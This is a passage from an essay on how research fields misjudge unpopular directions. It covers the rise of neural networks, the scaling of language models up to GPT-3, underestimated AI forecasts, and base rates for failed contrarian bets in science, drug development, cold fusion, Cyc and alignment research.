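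They also found a patient funder in the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton directed until 2013 (CIFAR, 2024). Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, dates the three men's collaboration at the institute to the programme's first year. The programme gave them regular contact with people who took the subject seriously, at a time when few conference reviewers did.

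The group's main idea in those years was unsupervised pre-training. This method trains one layer of a network to find patterns in unlabelled data, then trains the next layer on those patterns, and so on. By 2005 it was giving better results on small datasets, and it helped revive interest in neural networks. But it turned out to be unnecessary. LeCun later said that such improvements were "rendered moot" by large datasets, very large networks and fast computers. So CIFAR may have done more good by keeping the researchers together than by supporting their technique.

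### ImageNet, graphics processors and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li started building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly see, not to revive neural networks. Her earlier dataset had 9,000 images, and the new one would have 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut this to two years.

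ImageNet came out in 2009 to little attention, and Li set up a yearly contest to promote it. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each test image. SVM-based systems won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was only slightly more accurate than the 2010 winner.

The other missing part was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia released software that made its GPUs practical for other uses. Hinton's group used them for speech recognition in 2009. That year he told about a thousand people at NIPS that GPUs would make their programs roughly 30 times faster.

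Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and took five to six days to train on two GPUs. All five of its guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features.

The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the lead came from the basic method, which was similar to the one LeCun used in the 1990s. Krizhevsky's team added a simpler kind of unit that made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random so that they don't depend too much on one another. The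 most obvious change was size, since a network LeCun described in 1998 had only 60,000 weights.

Vision researchers were impressed but not immediately convinced. Malik, who attended the workshop where the team presented its results, recalls people asking whether the method would work for tasks other than labelling whole images and whether other laboratories could reproduce it. Researchers tested both, and within a year or two most had switched to it.

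### The groups the usual story leaves out

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher in Switzerland, objects that this history is mostly about three friends, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. In 2015 the three published a review of deep learning (the modern name for work on many-layered neural networks) in *Nature*. Schmidhuber (2015) replied in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that they mainly cited one another and ignored earlier work. For example, Alexey Ivakhnenko had published a way to train deep networks in 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971.

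For a newcomer judging a neglected direction, Schmidhuber's more recent examples matter most. His group worked on neural networks throughout the unpopular years with Swiss, German and European funding. In the 1990s it developed long short-term memory, a network design for sequences such as speech. He says these networks beat traditional speech recognisers on some tasks by 2007. In 2010 his group trained a plain network on a GPU and set a new record on MNIST. In 2011 its convolutional networks won a contest to recognise traffic signs. Their error rate was half that of human competitors and a third that of the next best system, which LeCun had co-written. Other convolutional networks had won contests as early as 2009. Schmidhuber therefore thinks it misleading to say that researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until ImageNet.

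Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the credit, but Krizhevsky's team acknowledged that their design was somewhat similar to the one his group had used. Still, Malik says vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy, and reading traffic signs is a much narrower task than recognising 1,000 kinds of object. Vision researchers could know about these successes and still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs.

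If Schmidhuber is right, neural networks were unfashionable, but some researchers always worked on them. A survey of only the main American conferences would have undercounted these researchers, much as a list of alignment organisations undercounts university groups today. The case is therefore better evidence about how a field treats a minority of its researchers than about ideas nobody is pursuing.

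### Did the field misjudge the idea?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker makes the best-known argument that neural networks had to wait for suitable machines. Hooker uses the title term for cases where researchers adopt an idea because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them inefficiently. Training a network requires multiplying large tables of numbers, and a processor that executes instructions one at a time spends much of its time moving those numbers to and from memory.

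People did try to build better machines. Some of the parallel computers of the 1980s suited the logic-based programs then popular in AI, but not neural networks. Others used custom chips that cost too much to keep improving, because few people wanted to buy them. GPUs avoided this problem because millions of gamers had already paid for their development.

By a rough estimate, a laboratory that trained LeCun's network in 1995 might have had to wait until about 2018 to train AlexNet without GPUs, or until about 2010 with them, which is close to when AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had about 1,000 times as many weights as LeCun's network and 20 times as many training images as MNIST. If computation grows in proportion to both, AlexNet needed about 20,000 times as much for each pass through the data. Simard and colleagues put the improvement in hardware at about thirtyfold over the eight years before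 2003, and at that rate a 20,000-fold increase takes about 23 years. GPUs provided a further factor of 30, equivalent to about eight years of improvement.

A richer laboratory could have produced AlexNet sooner. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. But the calculation suggests that even enthusiastic researchers could not have produced AlexNet on a university budget in 1998.

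Neural networks also lacked enough training data. LeCun says that when vision datasets had only a few thousand training images, older convolutional networks did far worse than the classical systems. They memorised the training images and then failed on new ones. AlexNet had the same problem even with 1.2 million images, until Krizhevsky's team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. Sceptics in the 1990s who worried about memorisation were right about the networks and datasets they had.

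Machine learning researchers turned away from neural networks because they wrongly expected large networks to get stuck in local minima during training. LeCun explains in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that networks just big enough for a task could get stuck, but larger ones seldom did. In the 1990s researchers could rarely train a network much bigger than the task required, so they saw the problem at its worst and assumed that bigger networks would have it too.

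The history of speech recognition suggests that researchers changed their minds quickly once they saw good results. The US defence agency DARPA had already paid for large collections of recorded speech. Hinton said on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* in 2026 that his group's 2009 system was only a little better than the best existing technology. Even so, the big speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google switched to neural networks, and the matter was settled by 2010.

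All this favours the view that the field judged neural networks fairly, given its machines and data. The main difficulty is that the field's opinion helped to determine what machines and data it had. Li says that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data". Building a dataset that size would have been hugely expensive before cheap online labour, but researchers who expected large networks to work would have had more reason to try. Low expectations also meant that few people bought neural-network chips. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done with different hardware, and there is also no way to test what a more hopeful field would have achieved in the 1990s.

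Researchers were also slow to reconsider neural networks. By the end of 2009 they had the ImageNet dataset, affordable GPUs and encouraging results in speech recognition, but no one entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest until 2012. LeCun saw that one could win and asked the students and postdocs in his lab to try, but according to Hinton they all declined. This delay of two or three years is the clearest mistake in this history, because the original reasons for turning away from neural networks no longer applied.

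Something similar may be happening to newer ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which their inventors designed to cope better with rotated objects. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for today's networks. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* says it has become difficult to publish anything that doesn't involve neural networks.

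### What an outsider could have known in 2000

A newcomer who asked around in 2000 would have found that many informed people had considered neural networks, and many had built them. Using the method from the earlier worked example, the newcomer would have put the chance that the idea was good close to zero.

But most of those attempts would have failed on ordinary photographs whether or not the idea was good. Suppose an attempt with 1995 equipment would fail 90% of the time if neural networks would eventually be the best method, and 98% of the time if they wouldn't. Ten such failures would then be only about as informative as the one unpublished six-month failure in the earlier example. They were, however, excellent evidence that a student who wanted to recognise photographs by 2003 should use something else.

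A newcomer who asked researchers why they objected to neural networks would have heard about small datasets, slow training, local minima and the need for what Simard and colleagues call "arcane black magic" to get good results. Small datasets and slow training were likely to matter less every year. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had argued in 1998 that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster computers. Anyone who took this seriously had a reason to reassess neural networks every few years.

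There was more evidence for neural networks than the title statistics suggest. LeCun's system was reading cheques, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gave a long comparison of methods on handwritten digits. These results showed that neural networks could do useful work, but vision researchers considered the task too easy to learn much from.

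The dissenters only partly understood what the majority had missed. Hinton and others had argued correctly in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel computers. But Hinton now says that he and his colleagues didn't realise in the following years that data and computing power were the main problem. In the mid-1980s he thought that backpropagation was a silly idea and that Boltzmann machines, a different kind of network, were the future. He withdrew from co-authoring an influential set of books because backpropagation was their main subject. A newcomer would have had trouble predicting that he would turn out to be right about neural networks but wrong about Boltzmann machines.

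Malik, by contrast, could say what would change his mind. He remembers telling Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used, and AlexNet provided them. Nobody could have run that test in 2000, but a smaller one was possible on a public dataset. In 2003, Simard and colleagues found that a plain two-layer network misclassified 1.6% of digits when trained on the original images, 1.1% when they added shifted and rotated copies, and 0.7% with elastic distortions. A newcomer who ran this experiment in 2000 would have learned that neural networks improved a great deal with more data. SVMs also improved when researchers trained them on distorted images, so the experiment couldn't have shown which method would benefit more from a million photographs.

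## Why did so few laboratories scale up language models before GPT-3?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any comparable one. Google had far more money and computers than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 used. In the 1990s the people who believed in neural networks had lacked the machines and data to prove their case. By 2020 several companies had both, so a shortage of either can't explain why they didn't build GPT-3 first.

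### The evidence before GPT-3

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how a network's error falls as its training data grow. They used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by the same percentage, between 5% and 22% depending on the task. Most theories predicted at least 29%. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew.

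OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It wrote surprisingly fluent text. It could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, though it usually did them badly. It scored 4% on one test of factual questions.

Then, in January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published a formula for the effect of size. Most of them worked at OpenAI. If N is the number of parameters and L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, then

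L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. In words, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so each doubling cuts it by about 5%, as long as the model has enough data and training. The number of layers and the network's other proportions made very little difference. The formula fitted models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion.

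"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, gave a formula that anyone could have used to estimate a much larger model's loss. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so its loss should be 117^(−0.076) = 0.70 times as high, a fall from about 2.3 to 1.6. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.6 to a choice among five.

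The scaling hypothesis goes much further than this formula, which predicts only loss. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes a strong version. According to this version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that the smooth decline in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

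### A tenfold step

Other laboratories were already scaling up language models before GPT-3, so this was never an unworked direction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists a series of models that grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and finally 17 billion. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* presented the last of these as the largest model ever published. But the last two increases before GPT-3 were each less than twofold, and OpenAI then went from 17 billion to 175 billion in one step.

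These figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Google had also built sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token and can therefore have many more for the same amount of computation.

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2, but it could often do a task after being shown a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55 and GPT-3 scored 85. GPT-3 also answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, which was more than any earlier system that couldn't look up answers. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

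### Why richer rivals held back

Gwern argues that the richer laboratories didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. On this account, Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, was too practical and short-term to spend millions on a speculative model like GPT-3. It built large sparse models mostly because it expected to be able to use them in products such as Google Translate.

DeepMind, Google's other big AI laboratory, expected to need new algorithms. Gwern thinks it planned to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain, such as memory and exploration, one at a time, and to scale up each one once somebody had found the right method. Such a plan would give a laboratory little reason to train a giant text predictor.

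OpenAI had fewer people and no rich parent company. Gwern compares it to a start-up betting on an important truth that its competitors reject. If the bet failed, OpenAI would lose little, because it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's approach.

This last point partly undermines the rest of the explanation, because it means that OpenAI and DeepMind could have acted differently without disagreeing. Suppose both thought scaling had a 20% chance of success, and success was worth 100 to either of them, giving the bet an expected value of 20. If OpenAI's next best project was worth 10 and DeepMind's was worth 30, only OpenAI should scale. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that DeepMind had less faith in the idea.

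Gwern was also judging only from what researchers wrote on Twitter and what their employers published. Laboratories can train models without announcing them, so a lack of publications may partly reflect secrecy.

Cost can't explain why Google and DeepMind didn't scale up language models before GPT-3. Gwern puts GPT-3's final training run at about $5 million at list prices, although the research leading up to it cost much more. The run used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day. That is only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go-playing program.

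Cost explains much of why universities didn't scale up language models. A professor who thought GPT-3 was a good idea still couldn't have paid for it, so the absence of university projects was hardly evidence against scaling. If only ten organisations could afford such a model, at most ten had turned it down, however many people worked on language. An expensive project with no obvious product also resembles the 5% case in the earlier worked example, where ten refusals are only weak evidence against a direction.

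### How long the lead lasted

On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 came out, Gwern noted that no other laboratory had published a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. By May 2022, according to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021, Google followed with PaLM in April 2022, and Facebook with OPT in May 2022. These rivals took between a year and a half and two years to publicly match GPT-3, though another organisation may have done so sooner.

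The laboratories probably changed their minds faster than those dates suggest. A model of this size takes months to plan, train and write up, and DeepMind had apparently started on Gopher long before its paper came out. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, which proved too pessimistic. GPT-3's published results persuaded people who hadn't been convinced by arguments, as AlexNet's had in computer vision.

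Rival laboratories' delay after May 2020 is better evidence of a mistake than their delay before it. Kaplan and colleagues published their formula only four months before GPT-3, which gave rivals too little time to read it and build a large model first. After GPT-3, the rivals knew that the method worked and roughly what it cost.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Judging a field's opinion from Twitter is risky, and researchers themselves can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked the researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree.

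One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP, given the computers and data that could exist this century. On average, the researchers guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did. This was the largest error in the survey. The researchers also underestimated support for three views that give linguistics or expert knowledge a larger role, each by 12 to 19 percentage points. For example, half of the researchers thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure.

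The survey took place in May and June 2022, so it can't show what people believed before GPT-3. By then, the success of large models had probably led people to overestimate how many others believed in scaling. The statement was also extreme, so a researcher could reject it and still want to build bigger models. In the same survey, 57% of respondents thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

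The sample wasn't representative either. It covered about 5% of people who qualified, and 58% of them lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter. But these biases would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 30 points.

A newcomer who asks "What does the field think of this direction?" is therefore asking people to guess one another's opinions. Asking more people doesn't help if they all share the same false impression, and 327 researchers together were still off by 30 points. Trusting the confident ones doesn't help much either. Those who said they were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error across the survey, about 21 points, while the slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. It is safer to ask each person what they themselves think of the direction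 and whether they have tried it.

Michael and colleagues point out that false impressions can also keep a junior researcher away from a topic they think is important. In 2022, a student who wanted to work on linguistic structure could easily have believed that only a small minority agreed with them, when half the researchers in the survey did.

### How much could anyone have known?

Gwern considers the success of scaling easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people. The case against this is fairly strong, and some of it comes from Gwern's own essay. Gwern had expected OpenAI's next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought other recent models showed the benefits of size starting to tail off. Gwern also knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at its size.

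Also, no one could explain why the formula worked. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that before their work no theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model trained on real text. A sceptic in 2020 could therefore treat the formula as a pattern that might stop at any time. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it had to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, and said this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that range.

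Even with a reliable forecast of the loss, laboratories could have predicted little about a model's abilities. GPT-3's loss appears to have been about 25% lower than GPT-2's, close to the 30% drop that the formula gives. Gwern writes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second appears to be in nats, the larger unit that Kaplan and colleagues used. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. Nobody knew in advance that a drop of this size would let a model pick up new tasks from a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

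The abilities of larger language models are still hard to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) describes tasks on which larger models improve steadily, others on which they level off, and some on which they get worse. Hu and colleagues trained a network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But the network relies on earlier accuracy scores for the task, and GPT-2's scores were too low to show a trend for many of the things GPT-3 could do.

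Some well-informed people were unimpressed even after seeing the results. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a version of BERT 500 times smaller. The BERT model had received extra training on each task, generally with more examples than GPT-3 saw. nost thought that either typing in examples was a poor way to find out what GPT-3 could do, or most of its extra size was wasted.

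In 2021 this was a reasonable objection, because the published scores fitted both explanations. But nost also expected future models not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and this was wrong, because later models have solved open problems in mathematics. nost had already withdrawn some of the post's claims by the time the post appeared.

Hindsight makes the sceptics look more foolish than they were. Gwern recalls that the initial consensus was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, and that half a year later researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Hindsight also skews the essay, which credits a few "diehard connectionists", including Moravec, Schmidhuber and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, with seeing what was coming, but leaves out people who were just as stubborn about ideas that failed.

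OpenAI therefore had good reasons to try GPT-3 but couldn't have been sure that it would work. Its rivals didn't need to be sure either. A company the size of Google could easily afford $5 million to test whether the formula held at 100 times the size, and a 10% chance of a result like GPT-3 would probably have justified the expense.

### Forecasts after GPT-3

Forecasters kept underestimating language models long after every major laboratory had started scaling them up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

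| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

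The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026.

Todd, whose forecasts were higher than most, gives two reasons for their errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misread benchmark scores. On the curve they tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise much faster than expected.

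These misses are less independent than they look, since most of the misses in the table could come from forecasters sharing one mistaken doubt that the faster trend would continue. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Underestimating AI progress matters most for directions that researchers rejected because models weren't good enough. A team that dropped an idea in 2024 because models couldn't follow a long proof, and expected to wait until 2030 for one that could, may be able to try it now. But underestimating progress in general doesn't necessarily mean that researchers undervalue any particular direction.

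## How often do unpopular research bets fail?

A contrarian bet is a bet on a research direction that most informed people in the field expect to fail or not to matter. The famous successes that people who make these bets often cite, such as neural networks and GPT-3, can't show how often such bets succeed, because hardly anyone remembers the ones that failed.

Suppose researchers make 1,000 contrarian bets and 20 succeed, a rate of 2%. If people later remember 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and about 10 failures. Anyone who judges from memory will think almost two thirds of contrarian bets succeed.

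To find the real failure rate, someone would have to list the bets before knowing how they turned out. Each year's list would include every direction that somebody was working on and most of the field expected to fail, with a definition of success and a deadline. Nobody seems to have kept such a list for whole research directions. Researchers don't register their directions, they rarely record which ones they expect to fail, and many failed attempts leave no publication. The result would also depend on the deadline. With a 15-year deadline on a 1995 list, neural networks for recognising photographs would have counted as a failure in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

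The available studies count smaller things, mostly papers and drugs.

### Unusual papers and patient grants

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They called a paper novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals were far apart in subject. One 2001 paper, which worked out how the epilepsy drug valproic acid acts on cells, scored highly because it connected research on gene regulation with research on psychiatric drugs. It later led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

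About 89% of papers contained no new pair. The most novel 1% in each field had 57% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among the most-cited 1%. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of that, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so more than 98 in 100 highly novel papers still don't make the most-cited 1%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle.

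In their first couple of years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Their advantage came entirely from citations in other fields. Even after 15 years, they were no more likely than ordinary papers to be big hits in their own field. A funder who asks researchers in the same field about a highly novel paper after two years will therefore tend to undervalue it.

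These papers resemble contrarian bets only loosely. An unusual combination of references needn't be unpopular. The main measure also ignored new combinations that no other paper reused within three years, which leaves out many ideas that nobody wanted, though Wang and colleagues got similar results when they dropped this condition. The study covered only published papers, whereas a contrarian direction in alignment could take three years and produce nothing.

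Studies of funders have a similar gap. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 scientists who had similar records and mostly relied on ordinary government grants. The institute funds its scientists for at least five years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The institute may have spotted promise that the comparison couldn't measure, so its way of funding may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't give the share of risky projects that failed.

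### Papers that waited decades

Some papers, called sleeping beauties, attract almost no attention for years and then suddenly become popular. They are closer to what a neglected researcher hopes for, but they are rare, at least under strict definitions. A literature review in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* reports that Glänzel and Garfield found 1.3 such papers per 10,000.

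The number of papers that count as "sleeping beauties" depends on how long a paper must go with few citations and how many it must then receive. In *Defining and identifying sleeping beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided fixed cut-offs and measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers spanning more than a century. According to IUB Newsroom, they found that delays ranged continuously from slight to extreme, with no clear line between sleeping beauties and normal papers. They also found no way to predict when interest would return.

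A long wait is still a bad sign for any particular paper. Filippo Radicchi, who worked on the study, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years to stay uncited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of attracting attention falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected.

A one-in-10,000 chance of success is probably too pessimistic for a contrarian bet in alignment. Most uncited papers didn't attempt anything ambitious, so they shouldn't be counted as failed bets. An idea can also succeed through a later paper while the original stays forgotten.

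### Nine in ten drugs fail

Drug companies leave much better records of their failures than researchers do. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed studies going back to 1963 and found that 80% to 91% of drugs that entered human trials never reached the market. Some of the team belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and they use these failures to argue for alternatives. But industry figures are no better. *Clinical development rates are falling*, published by pharmaphorum, puts the success rate at 10.4% in 2014 and 6.7% more recently.

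A drug can fail even when the idea behind it is good, so Shih (2018) and two colleagues at the drug company Vertex counted ideas instead of drugs. They defined an idea as a way of acting on the body paired with a disease, such as blocking a certain enzyme to treat asthma. Of the 10,480 ideas that companies had either dropped at least once or taken as far as applying for approval, 2,414 (23%) had led to an application for at least one drug.

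Companies had tried 83% of the unsuccessful ideas only once. Even among ideas that eventually worked, 37% of completed projects failed. If a good idea fails 37% of the time and a bad one always fails, a single failure cuts the odds that an idea is good by a little less than two thirds. The real failure rate for good ideas must be higher than 37%, because a good idea that failed on its only attempt is counted as unsuccessful. So some of the abandoned ideas would probably have worked on a second or third attempt.

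The 23% may be too high. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, use the same database and warn that it may miss drugs that companies drop very early.

Novel drugs fail more often than less novel ones. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) measured how much each molecule differed from all earlier drug candidates. A drug that was one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval, which would reduce a 10% chance to 7.6%. In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* calls a novel mechanism the most important predictor of failure in the final, largest trials.

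The success rate for drugs that act on a protein no earlier drug had targeted would be more useful. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) found that 35% of approved drugs had such novel targets, although more than 96% of trials used previously tested targets. These percentages seem to favor novel targets, but they don't give a success rate, because half of all trials involve only already approved drugs and one drug can go through many trials.

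Drugs are a better comparison than papers in one respect, since each drug is a multi-year project with a clear result. But a drug enters human trials only after a company's experts have chosen it and it has done well in earlier tests. A contrarian direction in alignment has usually not been screened this way, which is a reason to expect a lower success rate. Researchers can, however, change their approach partway through, which a company can't do with a molecule in a trial.

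### Cold fusion, Cyc and the Fifth Generation

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released a deadly dose of neutrons. Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. By November a panel for the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was unconvincing.

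A few groups kept working on cold fusion for decades, and a research company linked to Toyota supported Fleischmann and Pons in France. In 2015 Google began paying about 30 researchers to look again, at a cost of around $10 million. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of cold fusion.

Nearly all physicists abandoned this direction for good reasons. The experiment fit on a table, many capable people tried it, and the claim conflicted with well-tested physics. Neural networks also failed on photographs in the 1990s, but researchers then lacked the computers and data for a fair test.

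Cyc is harder to tell apart from neural networks as a bet. Douglas Lenat started it in Texas in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as logical rules, for example that people who have died stop buying things. He hoped that after roughly a decade Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never did so on the scale he wanted. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, by which time it had taken well over 1,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of rules and facts. It had some paying customers, but large language models had learned far more common sense from ordinary text.

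In 2000, Cyc and neural networks would have looked rather similar to an outsider. Each had a determined senior researcher behind it, some practical uses and an argument that the method would work much better once it was big enough. The best clue for telling them apart was that neural networks had public tests. Anyone could add training images and watch the error rate on handwritten digits fall. Cyc had no widely used test, so it was hard to tell whether another million rules brought it closer to its goal.

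Japan's Fifth Generation project failed even though it was popular. From 1982 the Japanese government spent about $400 million over ten years on parallel computers that would reason with logic, and hoped they would eventually translate languages and converse with people. American companies were worried enough to set up a joint research centre, where Lenat started Cyc. The project's engineers built working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers improved so quickly.

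The failure rate of unpopular research bets means little without the failure rate of popular ones, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. If 95% of unpopular bets and 80% of popular ones failed, the unpopular bets would succeed a quarter as often, but successes more than four times as valuable could make up for that.

### Alignment agendas that didn't work out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, started new technical directions in 2017. In a December 2020 update, it said that these had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the institute's main focus. Because the institute had kept most of the work private, a newcomer could learn that the directions had largely failed, but not exactly what it had tried or why it hadn't worked, and might spend a year repeating it.

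Sparse coding is a better-documented case. It uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a network's activity into simpler features. Arb Research lists a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave negative results and said it would make the method a lower priority. The team had tested whether these features helped detect harmful user requests. A linear probe, which is a much simpler method, did better, including on kinds of request it hadn't been trained on.

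This was a setback for one use of a popular method, but it didn't end the research direction. Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding from that year, including a paper that found sparse autoencoders work well for steering models if researchers choose the right features. The case is a warning about popular directions because many people had started working on this one before anyone had shown that the method beat simpler ones on practical tasks.

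Neither case gives a failure rate. Arb Research tries to record failures, but its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about. AE Studio comes closest to running an experiment that would measure the rate. The company has about 15 people who look for overlooked alignment ideas and build prototypes of them. Arb's review lists three of its publications for the year. If AE Studio published a list of every idea it had considered, with its reasons for dropping the ones it didn't pursue, alignment researchers could begin to estimate how often such ideas fail.

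### When a 2% chance is worth taking

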